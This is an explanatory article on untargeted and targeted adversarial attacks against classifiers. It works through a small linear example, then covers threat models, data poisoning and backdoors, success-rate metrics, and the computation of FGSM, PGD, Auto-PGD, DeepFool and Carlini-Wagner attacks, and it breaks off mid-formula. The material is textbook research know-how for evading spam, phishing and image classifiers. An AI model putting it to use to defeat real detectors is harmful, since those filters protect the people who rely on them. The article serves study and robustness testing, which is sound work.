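# Untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks on classifiers, and how attacker-controlled functions bias predictions

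## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the attacker's function

A classifier is a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier sorts photographs into classes such as cat, dog and truck. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2004, first on spam filters and later on the neural networks that recognise images, speech and text. The field is called adversarial machine learning.

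The best-known kind of attack adds a small, calculated change to an image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs that the image network AlexNet had classified correctly. The changes were hard to see, and a typical pixel moved by about 0.65 percent of its full range. AlexNet classified every altered photograph printed in the paper as "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

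### From numbers to classes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, written x. In Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* slides (2025), a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels is 1,440,000 integers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, have 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers. Researchers often rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

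The classifier computes from x one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that takes 30,720 weights and ten constants. A neural network stacks many such layers with nonlinear steps in between, but also outputs one logit per class.

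A much smaller linear classifier will serve as the running example. Its input is two numbers, x1 and x2, and it has three classes, A, B and C:

- zA = 2x1
- zB = 2x2
- zC = 5 − 2x1 − 2x2

At the input (3, 2) the logits are 6, 4 and −5, so the classifier predicts A. Suppose A is the true class. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, here 6 − 4 = 2. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

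Logits can be any size, so developers usually convert them into probabilities with a formula called softmax. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. In the example, e to the power of 6, 4 and −5 gives about 403.4, 54.6 and 0.007, so the probabilities are about 0.881 for A, 0.119 for B and 0.00001 for C. The probabilities are in the same order as the logits, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

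A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal. In the example, A and B tie along the diagonal x1 = x2. A and C tie where 4x1 + 2x2 = 5, and B and C tie where 2x1 + 4x2 = 5. The three lines meet at the point (5/6, 5/6).

In a plane with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, class C covers the lower left, including the origin. Class A covers the right side below the diagonal, and class B covers the top above the diagonal. The point (3, 2) is in A, slightly below the diagonal, so it is close to B and farther from C.

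The same geometry applies to real images, which need thousands of dimensions instead of two. Johnson (2019), in slides for a university course, describes a linear classifier as a set of flat surfaces that divide a high-dimensional space into regions. In a neural network, the surfaces can be curved. An attacker looks for a small change to an input that moves it across one of these surfaces.

### The loss and its gradient

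Developers set the weights using examples with known labels. They measure how badly the classifier does on these examples with a number called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. In an example from Stanford's slides, a photograph of a cat gets logits of 3.2 for cat and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.13, so the loss is 2.04. At the point (3, 2) in the running example, the true class has a probability of 0.881, so the loss is only 0.127.

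Training then lowers the average loss in small steps, each guided by the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), explains how an attacker can use the gradient to raise the loss instead. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small on fixed data, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to make the loss large. The attacker therefore needs the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry for each input number.

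For a linear classifier with softmax, this gradient is the sum of the classes' weight vectors, each multiplied by that class's probability (minus 1 for the true class). At (3, 2), class A contributes −0.119 times (2, 0), class B contributes 0.119 times (0, 2), and class C contributes almost nothing, so the gradient is about (−0.24, 0.24). The loss rises at the same rate when x1 falls as when x2 rises.

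When a classifier has only two input numbers, a change big enough to matter is easy to spot. An image has so many numbers that small changes to each can add up to a large change in the score. If an attacker may change each number by at most a small amount ε, and moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises a linear score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each of the 3,072 contributions may be tiny, but they all raise the score.

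Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because of this linear behaviour. Earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. The question remains open. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mention another possible explanation, that image models rely on features that do not match human perception.

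The direction of a change to an image affects a classifier's prediction far more than the size of the change does. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Calculated changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but about half of them still got the right label.

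### Distances and the perturbation budget

Most research on images measures how small a change is with one of two distances. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the change in each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest change in any single number. Moving from (3, 2) to (2.7, 2.4) changes the two numbers by −0.3 and 0.4, which gives an L2 distance of 0.5 and an L-infinity distance of 0.4.

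An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel by up to the limit, while an L2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest hardly change. The sizes of the two limits also can't be compared directly. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by ε, the L-infinity distance is ε but the L2 distance is about 55ε.

The perturbation budget is the largest distance that the attacker may move an input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues fix this budget and search within it for the input that the classifier gets wrong with the most confidence. Szegedy and colleagues instead search for the smallest change that produces the class they want.

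Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that attacking with a fixed perturbation budget tests security better than finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A real attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment of the classifier would undo the attack. A tester can also raise the budget step by step and plot how accuracy falls. Finding the smallest change is still useful for measuring a classifier's sensitivity.

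The attacker needs an altered input that still does its job, and a distance measure only approximates this requirement. A spam email has to remain readable, so the limit might be a number of changed words. An attacker who hides malicious code in a PDF file can add content but cannot safely remove any. An altered image usually has to look normal to a person, which a small L2 or L-infinity distance does not guarantee.

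### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and read its answers. Many attacks fall in between, such as those where the attacker knows a network's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call these gray-box attacks.

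Black-box attackers can't compute the model's gradient directly, but they have several ways to work around this. If the service returns a score for each class, they can estimate the gradient from how the scores change as they alter the input. If it returns only a label, they have to trace the decision boundary by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

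The attacker can also train a substitute model, compute the attack on it, and try the result on the real target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was computed on. Transfer rates vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer among six small digit classifiers, changes computed on one model fooled another on 2 to 87 percent of the images.

Few real attackers have white-box access. Researchers assume it anyway because it is the worst case, and a classifier that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. Biggio and Roli point out that attackers with no knowledge at all are also rare. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures its developers trained it on.

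### From spam filters to image networks

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who rewrites each spam message x as A(x). Each change carries a penalty, and the adversary makes the changes with the lowest total penalty that get the message through, or none if the penalty exceeds the gain. Their adversary knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers with less information. These early attacks targeted simple, mostly linear filters, and for some years nonlinear classifiers looked safer. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 test in which the most aggressive attack got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, but that attack was suited to linear classifiers. Later in 2013, Biggio and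 colleagues used gradients to evade nonlinear detectors and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found much the same thing that year, while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They had expected that changing an image's class would require visibly altering the object or its background.

### The attacker's function and where it acts

The attacker controls a function A that turns an input x into an altered input A(x). The function may run a new optimisation for every input or follow a fixed recipe, such as adding the same pattern to every image. NIST's glossary defines a functional attack as one optimised for a whole set of data instead of one input at a time.

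The rule does not have to involve any mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

An attacker can apply a function to an input after training or to the training data, or insert it into the code or the model.

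In an evasion attack, the attacker applies A to an input after training, at what researchers call deployment or test time. The classifier f is unchanged, but it receives A(x) instead of x and outputs f(A(x)). Every attack described so far is an evasion attack. The attacker needs some control over the classifier's input but no access to the training process.

Poisoning attacks interfere with a model while its developers are training it. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, and sometimes changes their labels. The developers then run their own unmodified code on the tampered data and get a different classifier. It may misclassify ordinary inputs, or it may have a backdoor, which makes it misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, a mark that the attacker also planted in the training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones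 in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

An attacker with deeper access can change the code or the weights instead of the data. Vassilev and colleagues give the examples of a tampered random number generator, a tampered third-party library, and a supplier who adds malicious code to a model before passing it on. The risk also arises in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and any of them can send a malicious update. In these cases the attacker's rule may be inside the system, so altered inputs no longer have to come from outside.

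The phrase "poisoned function" has no fixed technical meaning. NIST's glossary defines data poisoning, model poisoning and trojans, but has no entry for it. It could mean either the rule A that does the poisoning or the classifier that is poisoned. Here, it means a classifier, or a step of its pipeline, that the attacker has altered. The rule A is always called the attacker's function.

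## What untargeted and targeted mean

Both goals fit one formula. Let x be an input whose true class is y, and let A be the attacker's function. The attack succeeds on x if

f(A(x)) ∈ T

where T is the set of classes that the attacker will accept. In an untargeted attack, T contains every class except y. In a targeted attack, T contains a single class t, which the attacker has chosen and which must differ from y. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write the two goals this way. The altered input must also stay within the perturbation budget. Without that limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog and claim a success.

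In the running example, the point (3, 2) belongs to class A, so an untargeted attack has T = {B, C}. Suppose the budget is an L2 distance of 1. The region of class B begins about 0.71 away, so an untargeted attack can succeed, and so can an attack targeted at B. An attack targeted at C cannot succeed, because the nearest point of class C is about 2.46 away.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin at the altered input is negative. A targeted attack succeeds only when the logit of the target class t is the highest of all, not just higher than that of the true class. At the point (0.7, 1), the logits of A, B and C are 1.4, 2.0 and 1.6. C's logit is higher than that of the true class, A, but B's is the highest. The classifier therefore predicts B, which is enough for an untargeted attack but not for one targeting C.

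T can also be any size in between. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes: airplane, automobile, ship and truck. If an attacker wants the classifier to mistake a deer for any vehicle, T contains those four of the nine wrong classes.

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, consider these intermediate cases from the defender's side. They argue that only some errors are useful to an attacker. For example, a malicious program classified as harmless does more damage than a harmless one classified as malicious. Their defender fills in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each wrong one, entering 1 where the error matters and 0 elsewhere. The 1s in each row mark the set T for that source class, and if a row has none, the defender ignores attacks on that class. The entries can also be numbers of any size, so that an attack is scored by how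 much harm it does instead of only as a success or failure.

### Which class, and which inputs

Researchers use "targeted" to describe either which wrong class the attacker wants, as above, or which inputs the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong.

The second sense is older in the literature on machine learning security. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on systems such as network intrusion detectors. It called an attack targeted if it focuses on one input or a small set of inputs, and indiscriminate if it has a looser aim such as "any false negative", and it described this as a continuous spectrum. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrated it with spam. A spammer who must get one particular message past the filter is making a targeted attack, while one who needs only one of many variants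 of a message to get through is making an indiscriminate attack.

Neither spammer can choose which wrong class the classifier predicts, because the 2010 analysis covers only two classes. The researchers left classifiers with more classes to future work, noting that extending the analysis of errors to them is not straightforward.

With three or more classes, an attacker can also choose which wrong class to aim for. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the term "error specificity" for this choice. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong class, and error-generic if any will do. Biggio and Roli classify attacks by both the choice of inputs and the choice of class. They use "targeted" and "indiscriminate" only for the choice of inputs, and warn in a footnote that other researchers use the same two words for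 the choice of class. The clearest labels are in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues. It calls an attack sample-specific or sample-generic depending on the choice of inputs, and error-specific or error-generic depending on the choice of wrong class.

The word "targeted" is still used in more than one sense. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack targeted if the attacker selects the class of the adversarial example. They call a poisoning attack targeted if it changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples, whichever wrong class results. A targeted poisoning attack could therefore be untargeted in the sense they use for evasion.

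The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Any wrong class will do | One chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular inputs** | A person wears specially printed glasses so that a face recognition system does not recognise them | The person wears glasses that make the system identify them as one particular other person |
| **Inputs in general** | An attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier makes as many errors as possible | An attacker plants a backdoor that makes the classifier give every image with the trigger the same chosen class |

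The glasses come from a study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which the attackers printed a pattern on the frames. In both cases the attacker cares about one face. The altered photographs that AlexNet classified as "ostrich" belong in the bottom right cell, because Szegedy and colleagues chose the class but could have used any correctly classified photograph.

From here on, "targeted" and "untargeted" refer only to the wrong class, except in NIST's term "targeted poisoning".

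### Hard cases

If a classifier has only two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal. Someone who disguises a malicious PDF file needs the detector to label the file benign in either case. The input's true class still matters, though. Barreno and colleagues distinguish attacks that let harmful inputs through from attacks that get harmless ones blocked. As an example of the second kind, they describe a merchant who wants a security system to treat a competitor's customers as intruders.

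**Similar classes.** ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, includes more than 100 breeds of dog. An attack that makes a classifier mistake a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier counts as a full untargeted success. Such results are expected because the error-generic attack that Biggio and Roli describe pushes an input towards the wrong class that already scores highest. The mistake would hardly matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs. A tester who wants to count only serious errors can leave all the dog breeds out of T, or give confusions between them a weight of zero.

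If a classifier already gets an input x wrong, an untargeted attack succeeds without changing it, with A(x) = x. For example, if the classifier labels an unmodified photograph of a cat as "dog", an untargeted attack has already succeeded, and so has an attack targeted at "dog", but not one targeted at "truck". Researchers therefore often leave such inputs out of their tests.

**Classifiers that can abstain.** Some classifiers can decline to choose a class. The spam filter SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", and the phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe passes uncertain pages to human analysts. An abstention is not a wrong class, so it is not a success under the formula unless the tester adds it to T. Whether to add it depends on what happens to the input next. SpamBayes users see their "unsure" messages, so that label suits a spammer almost as well as "not spam". An analyst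 still has to judge an uncertain phishing page, so the attacker has not yet succeeded when the detector abstains.

Letting a classifier abstain can also serve as a defence. Biggio and Roli report a test on a humanoid robot's vision system, which recognises 28 kinds of object. One version of the classifier rejected inputs whose internal features were far from those of any training example. This helped only against small changes, and it caused some extra errors when there was no attack. When larger changes were allowed, the altered images had features indistinguishable from those of the target class, even though they still looked nothing like that class.

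### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The formula compares the prediction on the altered input with the true class of the original. Other researchers make a different comparison. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. Write x′ for the altered input A(x), and c for the function that gives every input its true class. Then x′ is an adversarial example if:

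- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier has changed its answer (prediction change)
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the altered input (error region)
- f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong for the original input (corrupted instance)

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change has not altered the true class. Both conditions usually hold when the classifier is accurate and the change is barely visible. The table gives the results when one condition fails, using a photograph of a cat and a handwritten 3 that the attacker has turned into a real 8.

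| What happens | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat: the answer goes from "cat" to "dog" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cat: the answer goes from "dog" to "cat" | Yes | No | No |
| Cat: the answer stays "dog" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 turned into 8: the answer goes from "3" to "8" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 turned into 8: the answer stays "3" | No | Yes | No |

The second row is awkward for the prediction-change definition because the attacker has corrected the classifier's mistake. The last two rows matter more for theory. When the digit changes from 3 to 8, a classifier that changes its prediction to 8 is right, but this counts against it under two of the definitions. If it still predicts 3, it is wrong, but this counts against it only under the error-region definition.

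The error-region and prediction-change definitions can give opposite results for the same classifier. Suppose inputs are long strings of bits (zeros and ones), the true rule is "yes if the first two bits are both 1", and the classifier has learned exactly this rule. It never makes an error, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples, however many bits the attacker may change. Under the prediction-change definition, every input is vulnerable to an attacker who may change two bits, because changing one or both of the first two bits is always enough to flip the classifier's answer. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of this kind and found that the definitions sometimes lead to very different bounds. They recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake.

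They also used it to prove that if the inputs are random strings of n bits and a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of them, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50 percent. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 bits. The result holds for any classifier with that initial error, but the researchers do not extend it to photographs, which are not random strings.

Other theorists use different names. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), the "ball" is the set of inputs within the budget. Its "exact-in-the-ball" notion of robustness corresponds to the error region, and its "constant-in-the-ball" notion corresponds to the corrupted instance. The paper describes the two notions as contradictory in some respects. If the handwritten digit's true class changes inside the ball, a classifier cannot both keep its answer constant and always be right.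 *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that guaranteeing a constant answer guarantees stability, which may come at the expense of accuracy.

Most experiments nevertheless compare the prediction with the original label, because testers already have the labels of their test images, whereas the error-region definition requires the true class of every altered image. That class may sometimes be unclear. Diochnos and colleagues mention altered images so confusing that a person with little time to decide might well reply "I do not know".

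The stricter definition in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) avoids part of the problem by requiring that the classifier's answer be wrong and that the original class remain the most probable one for the altered input. This excludes the 3 that has become an 8. Targeted attacks need the same condition, because an attacker who wants the answer "8" and draws a real 8 has not deceived the classifier. The formula with T relies on the perturbation budget to exclude such cases.

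### Success rates

The attack success rate is the share of eligible inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Papers differ on which inputs are eligible. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, count only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number, and their formula does not restrict which original inputs count.

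Suppose a classifier correctly labels 800 of 1,000 photographs, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 600 of those 800. The success rate among photographs it originally labeled correctly is 600/800, or 75 percent. If a tester attacks all 1,000 and the other 200 stay wrong, the rate is 800/1,000, or 80 percent. The difference is larger for weak attacks. An attack that changes no predictions scores 0 percent by the first method and 20 percent by the second.

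Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also report adversarial accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. It equals the original accuracy × (1 − the success rate), here 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20 percent. A low adversarial accuracy can therefore come from a strong attack or a poor classifier.

When measuring a targeted success rate, the tester must also exclude inputs that truly belong to the target class, because the target has to be a wrong label. If the target is always "ostrich", the tester leaves out photographs of ostriches.

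A targeted attack can also cause an error without producing the target class. Suppose 800 photographs are eligible, and the classifier assigns the target class to 300 of the altered versions and some other wrong class to 200. The targeted success rate is 37.5 percent, but the classifier gets 62.5 percent of the altered photographs wrong.

The result of a targeted attack also depends on which targets the tester picks. Ten classes make 90 pairs of source and target classes, and 1,000 classes make 999,000. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish the average result over all pairs from the result for the hardest pair. A single targeted result is hard to interpret unless the tester explains how they chose the targets.

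All these rates describe a particular attack, which may overlook an adversarial example. The measured success rate is then lower than the share of inputs that could be attacked successfully. Zhang and colleagues use another measure, probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a random change to an input fails to fool the classifier. If only one change in a million fools the classifier, the input is almost perfectly robust by this measure, but an attacker who can find that change will still succeed.

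### Untargeted success as a union

An exhaustive attack always finds an altered input that achieves its goal if the budget allows one. An exhaustive untargeted attack succeeds on an input exactly when an exhaustive targeted attack succeeds on it for at least one wrong class, because every wrong answer is a possible target.

Zhang and Evans use the same fact in reverse to prove that an input is safe from untargeted attacks. They check the wrong classes one at a time, and must show for every one that no allowed change to the input can raise its logit above that of the true class.

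The success rates for the individual targets do not determine the untargeted rate, because attacks aimed at different targets can succeed on the same inputs. For example, targeted attacks on 100 inputs of the same class might succeed on 40, 30 and 20 inputs for the three possible targets. The untargeted attack would then succeed on between 40 inputs, if the largest set contains the other two, and 90, if none of the sets overlap. If the three results were statistically independent, the number would be about 66, but inputs close to one boundary may well be close to others too.

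With an exhaustive attack and the same inputs and budget, the untargeted success rate is at least as high as the success rate on the easiest target. In this example, that minimum is above the average targeted success rate of 30 percent.

In practice, attacks are not exhaustive, and an untargeted search can fail where a targeted one would have succeeded. If a test finds more targeted than untargeted successes on the same inputs and with the same budget, the untargeted search has missed some. Testers can fix this by running a targeted attack toward each wrong class and counting an untargeted success whenever any of them produces an error. That takes 9 runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

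## How each attack is computed

An attacker who can compute gradients can change a prediction by raising the loss on the true class y (an untargeted attack) or lowering the loss on a target class t (a targeted attack). L(x, k) is the loss the classifier would have on input x if k were the right answer. Zhang and colleagues express both attacks as minimising a weighted sum of the distance from x to the altered input x′ and a loss term, which is −L(x′, y) for an untargeted attack and L(x′, t) for a targeted one.

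With z(k) for the logit of class k, the cross-entropy loss is

L(x, k) = −z(k) + log(sum of e^z over all classes)

Raising L(x, y) pushes the true logit down and the other logits up, each in proportion to its current probability. Lowering L(x, t) pushes the target logit up and all the others down, again in proportion to their probabilities. At the point (3, 2) in the running example, the best directions are:

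- to raise the loss on A: (−0.24, 0.24)
- to lower the loss on B: (−1.76, 1.76)
- to lower the loss on C: (−3.76, −2.24)

The directions for A and B are parallel because B has nearly all the probability not assigned to A. An untargeted attack from this point therefore moves toward B. An attack targeted at C has to lower the probabilities of both A and B.

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, lists three ways to pose the attacker's problem: find the smallest change that fools the classifier, find the most damaging change within a size limit, or minimise a weighted sum of distance and loss. With suitable settings, all three give the same optimum. DeepFool looks for the smallest change, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent work within a size limit, and the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum. These four methods date from 2014 to 2017, and later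 attacks mostly refine them.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an attack that takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input number by the full budget ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L(x, y))

In the running example, the signs are minus for x1 and plus for x2. A budget of 0.5 moves the input to (2.5, 2.5), on the boundary between A and B. A budget of 0.6 moves it to (2.4, 2.6), where the logits are 4.8, 5.2 and −5, so the classifier predicts B.

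Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the targeted form, which subtracts the step and uses the target's loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of L(x, t))

If the target is C, the attack lowers both input values. A budget of 0.6 moves the input to (2.4, 1.4), where the logits for A, B and C are 4.8, 2.8 and −2.6, so the classifier still predicts A. Reaching C takes a budget of more than 1.83, which is 3.7 times the budget needed to reach B.

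The method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, because moving every number by the full budget changes a linear score as much as an L-infinity limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent.

A much smaller budget can be enough for a larger image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that a linear classifier's weights for two classes differ by 0.01 at every value, and that the budget is 2/255, or two brightness levels out of 255. Moving every value in the right direction changes the gap between the two logits by

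150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

This multiplies the ratio of the two classes' probabilities by more than 100,000. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the gap would typically change by only about 0.03.

A neural network is only roughly linear, so the gradient describes the loss near the original image but can be a poor guide after one long step. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the one-step method produced error rates of about 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32, so making the budget 16 times larger barely helped.

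### Projected gradient descent

The natural remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats

x ← P(x + α · sign(gradient of L(x, y)))

where α is the step size and P, the projection, returns any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. For an L-infinity budget, P cuts each number back to within ε of its original value. For an L2 budget, it shortens the whole change to length ε. The targeted form again subtracts the step and uses L(x, t).

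With a budget of 0.6 and steps of 0.25, the running example moves from (3, 2) to (2.75, 2.25) and then to (2.5, 2.5). The third step would reach (2.25, 2.75), but the projection returns it to (2.4, 2.6), the same point the single step reached. On a neural network, the gradient changes between steps, so taking several small steps can give a very different result from taking a single step.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a targeted version of the repeated step. It targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it produces errors such as classifying a dog as an airplane instead of trivial confusions between similar classes. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the network misclassified more than 99 percent of the images altered this way.

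PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better.

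Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in standard PGD: its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, then halves it and resumes from the best point so far whenever progress stalls. They tested the attacks on 43 networks intended to be robust. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy under attack was 54.8 percent for the best standard version of PGD and 54.0 percent for Auto-PGD. Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the step size, as standard PGD with a loss based directly on logits lowered average accuracy to 50.4 percent.

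Untargeted attacks that use the cross-entropy loss fail when a classifier's logits are very large. Multiplying every logit in the running example by 100 gives the point (3, 2) logits of 600, 400 and −500. This doesn't change the classifier's prediction at any point, so the nearest boundary stays where it was. But the probability of B is now about 10 to the power of −87, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss on A is then zero, and the attack never leaves its starting point. The loss on B still has a large gradient, so an attack targeted at B would work.

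Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 81.3 percent on unaltered images. Untargeted Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7 percent, which made the network look robust. The same attack with a different loss reduced accuracy to 44.5 percent, and a targeted version reduced it to 41.2 percent.

The replacement loss is the difference of logits ratio. It subtracts the highest other logit from the true class's logit, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and reverses the sign. At (3, 2) the loss is −2/11, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it.

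### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest change that causes an error. In a linear classifier, the L2 distance from an input to its boundary with class k is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors:

distance = |z(k) − z(y)| / ‖w(k) − w(y)‖

At (3, 2), the logit gap between A and B is 2 and the weight difference is (−2, 2), which has length √8, so the distance to their boundary is 2/√8, or 0.71. For A and C, the gap is 11 and the weight difference is (−4, −2), which has length √20, so the distance is 2.46. DeepFool steps straight to the nearer boundary, reaching it at (2.5, 2.5). It then lengthens the step by 2 percent to cross the boundary, which gives (2.49, 2.51).

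For a neural network, DeepFool treats the logits as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. It doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the L2 norm of its changes averaged 0.19 percent of the image's norm. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7 percent to fool the network on 90 percent of images. This comparison favours DeepFool because the sign method isn't designed to keep L2 distance small. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image on this network, about ten times as long as the sign method.

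DeepFool always moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary, so the attacker can't choose which wrong class the classifier predicts. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) therefore lists it only as an untargeted attack. The running example shows why changing DeepFool to step to the boundary between the true class and a target class may not be enough to make the classifier predict the target.

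The shortest step from (3, 2) to the boundary between A and C is (−2.2, −1.1), which ends at (0.8, 0.9). At that point, A and C both have a logit of 1.6, but B has 1.8, so the classifier predicts B. The nearest point of region C is the corner (5/6, 5/6), where all three classes tie. This corner is slightly farther from (3, 2) than the boundary point is, at a distance of 2.461 instead of 2.460, and lies in a different direction.

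*Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) describes several targeted versions of DeepFool. The basic version repeats the step towards the target class until the classifier predicts that class or the change to the image becomes too large. It can get stuck, so a recursive version starts again from the altered image. The paper's own version uses the gradients of only the original and target classes, so each step takes less computation when there are many classes. It can also continue until the classifier gives the target class a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

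A step computed from A and C alone has length zero at (0.8, 0.9), because their logits are equal there. Labib and colleagues use a small overshoot to prevent steps from vanishing. The attack can also step towards the boundary between C and whichever class currently has the highest logit. From (0.8, 0.9), this step reaches (0.78, 0.86), where C's logit equals B's and exceeds A's. The total distance is 2.50, slightly more than the minimum of 2.46.

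For a linear classifier, finding the exact nearest point of a target class is a standard optimisation problem. As Chan explains, the target's region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region covering all the wrong classes is generally not convex. In the running example, (3, 3.1) belongs to B and (1, 0) belongs to C, but the point halfway between them belongs to A. Chan concludes that targeted attacks are easier to analyse than untargeted ones, even though they never need a smaller change.

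### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner build the requirement to beat every class into the objective. For a change δ, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f = max(highest logit other than the target's − z(t), −κ)

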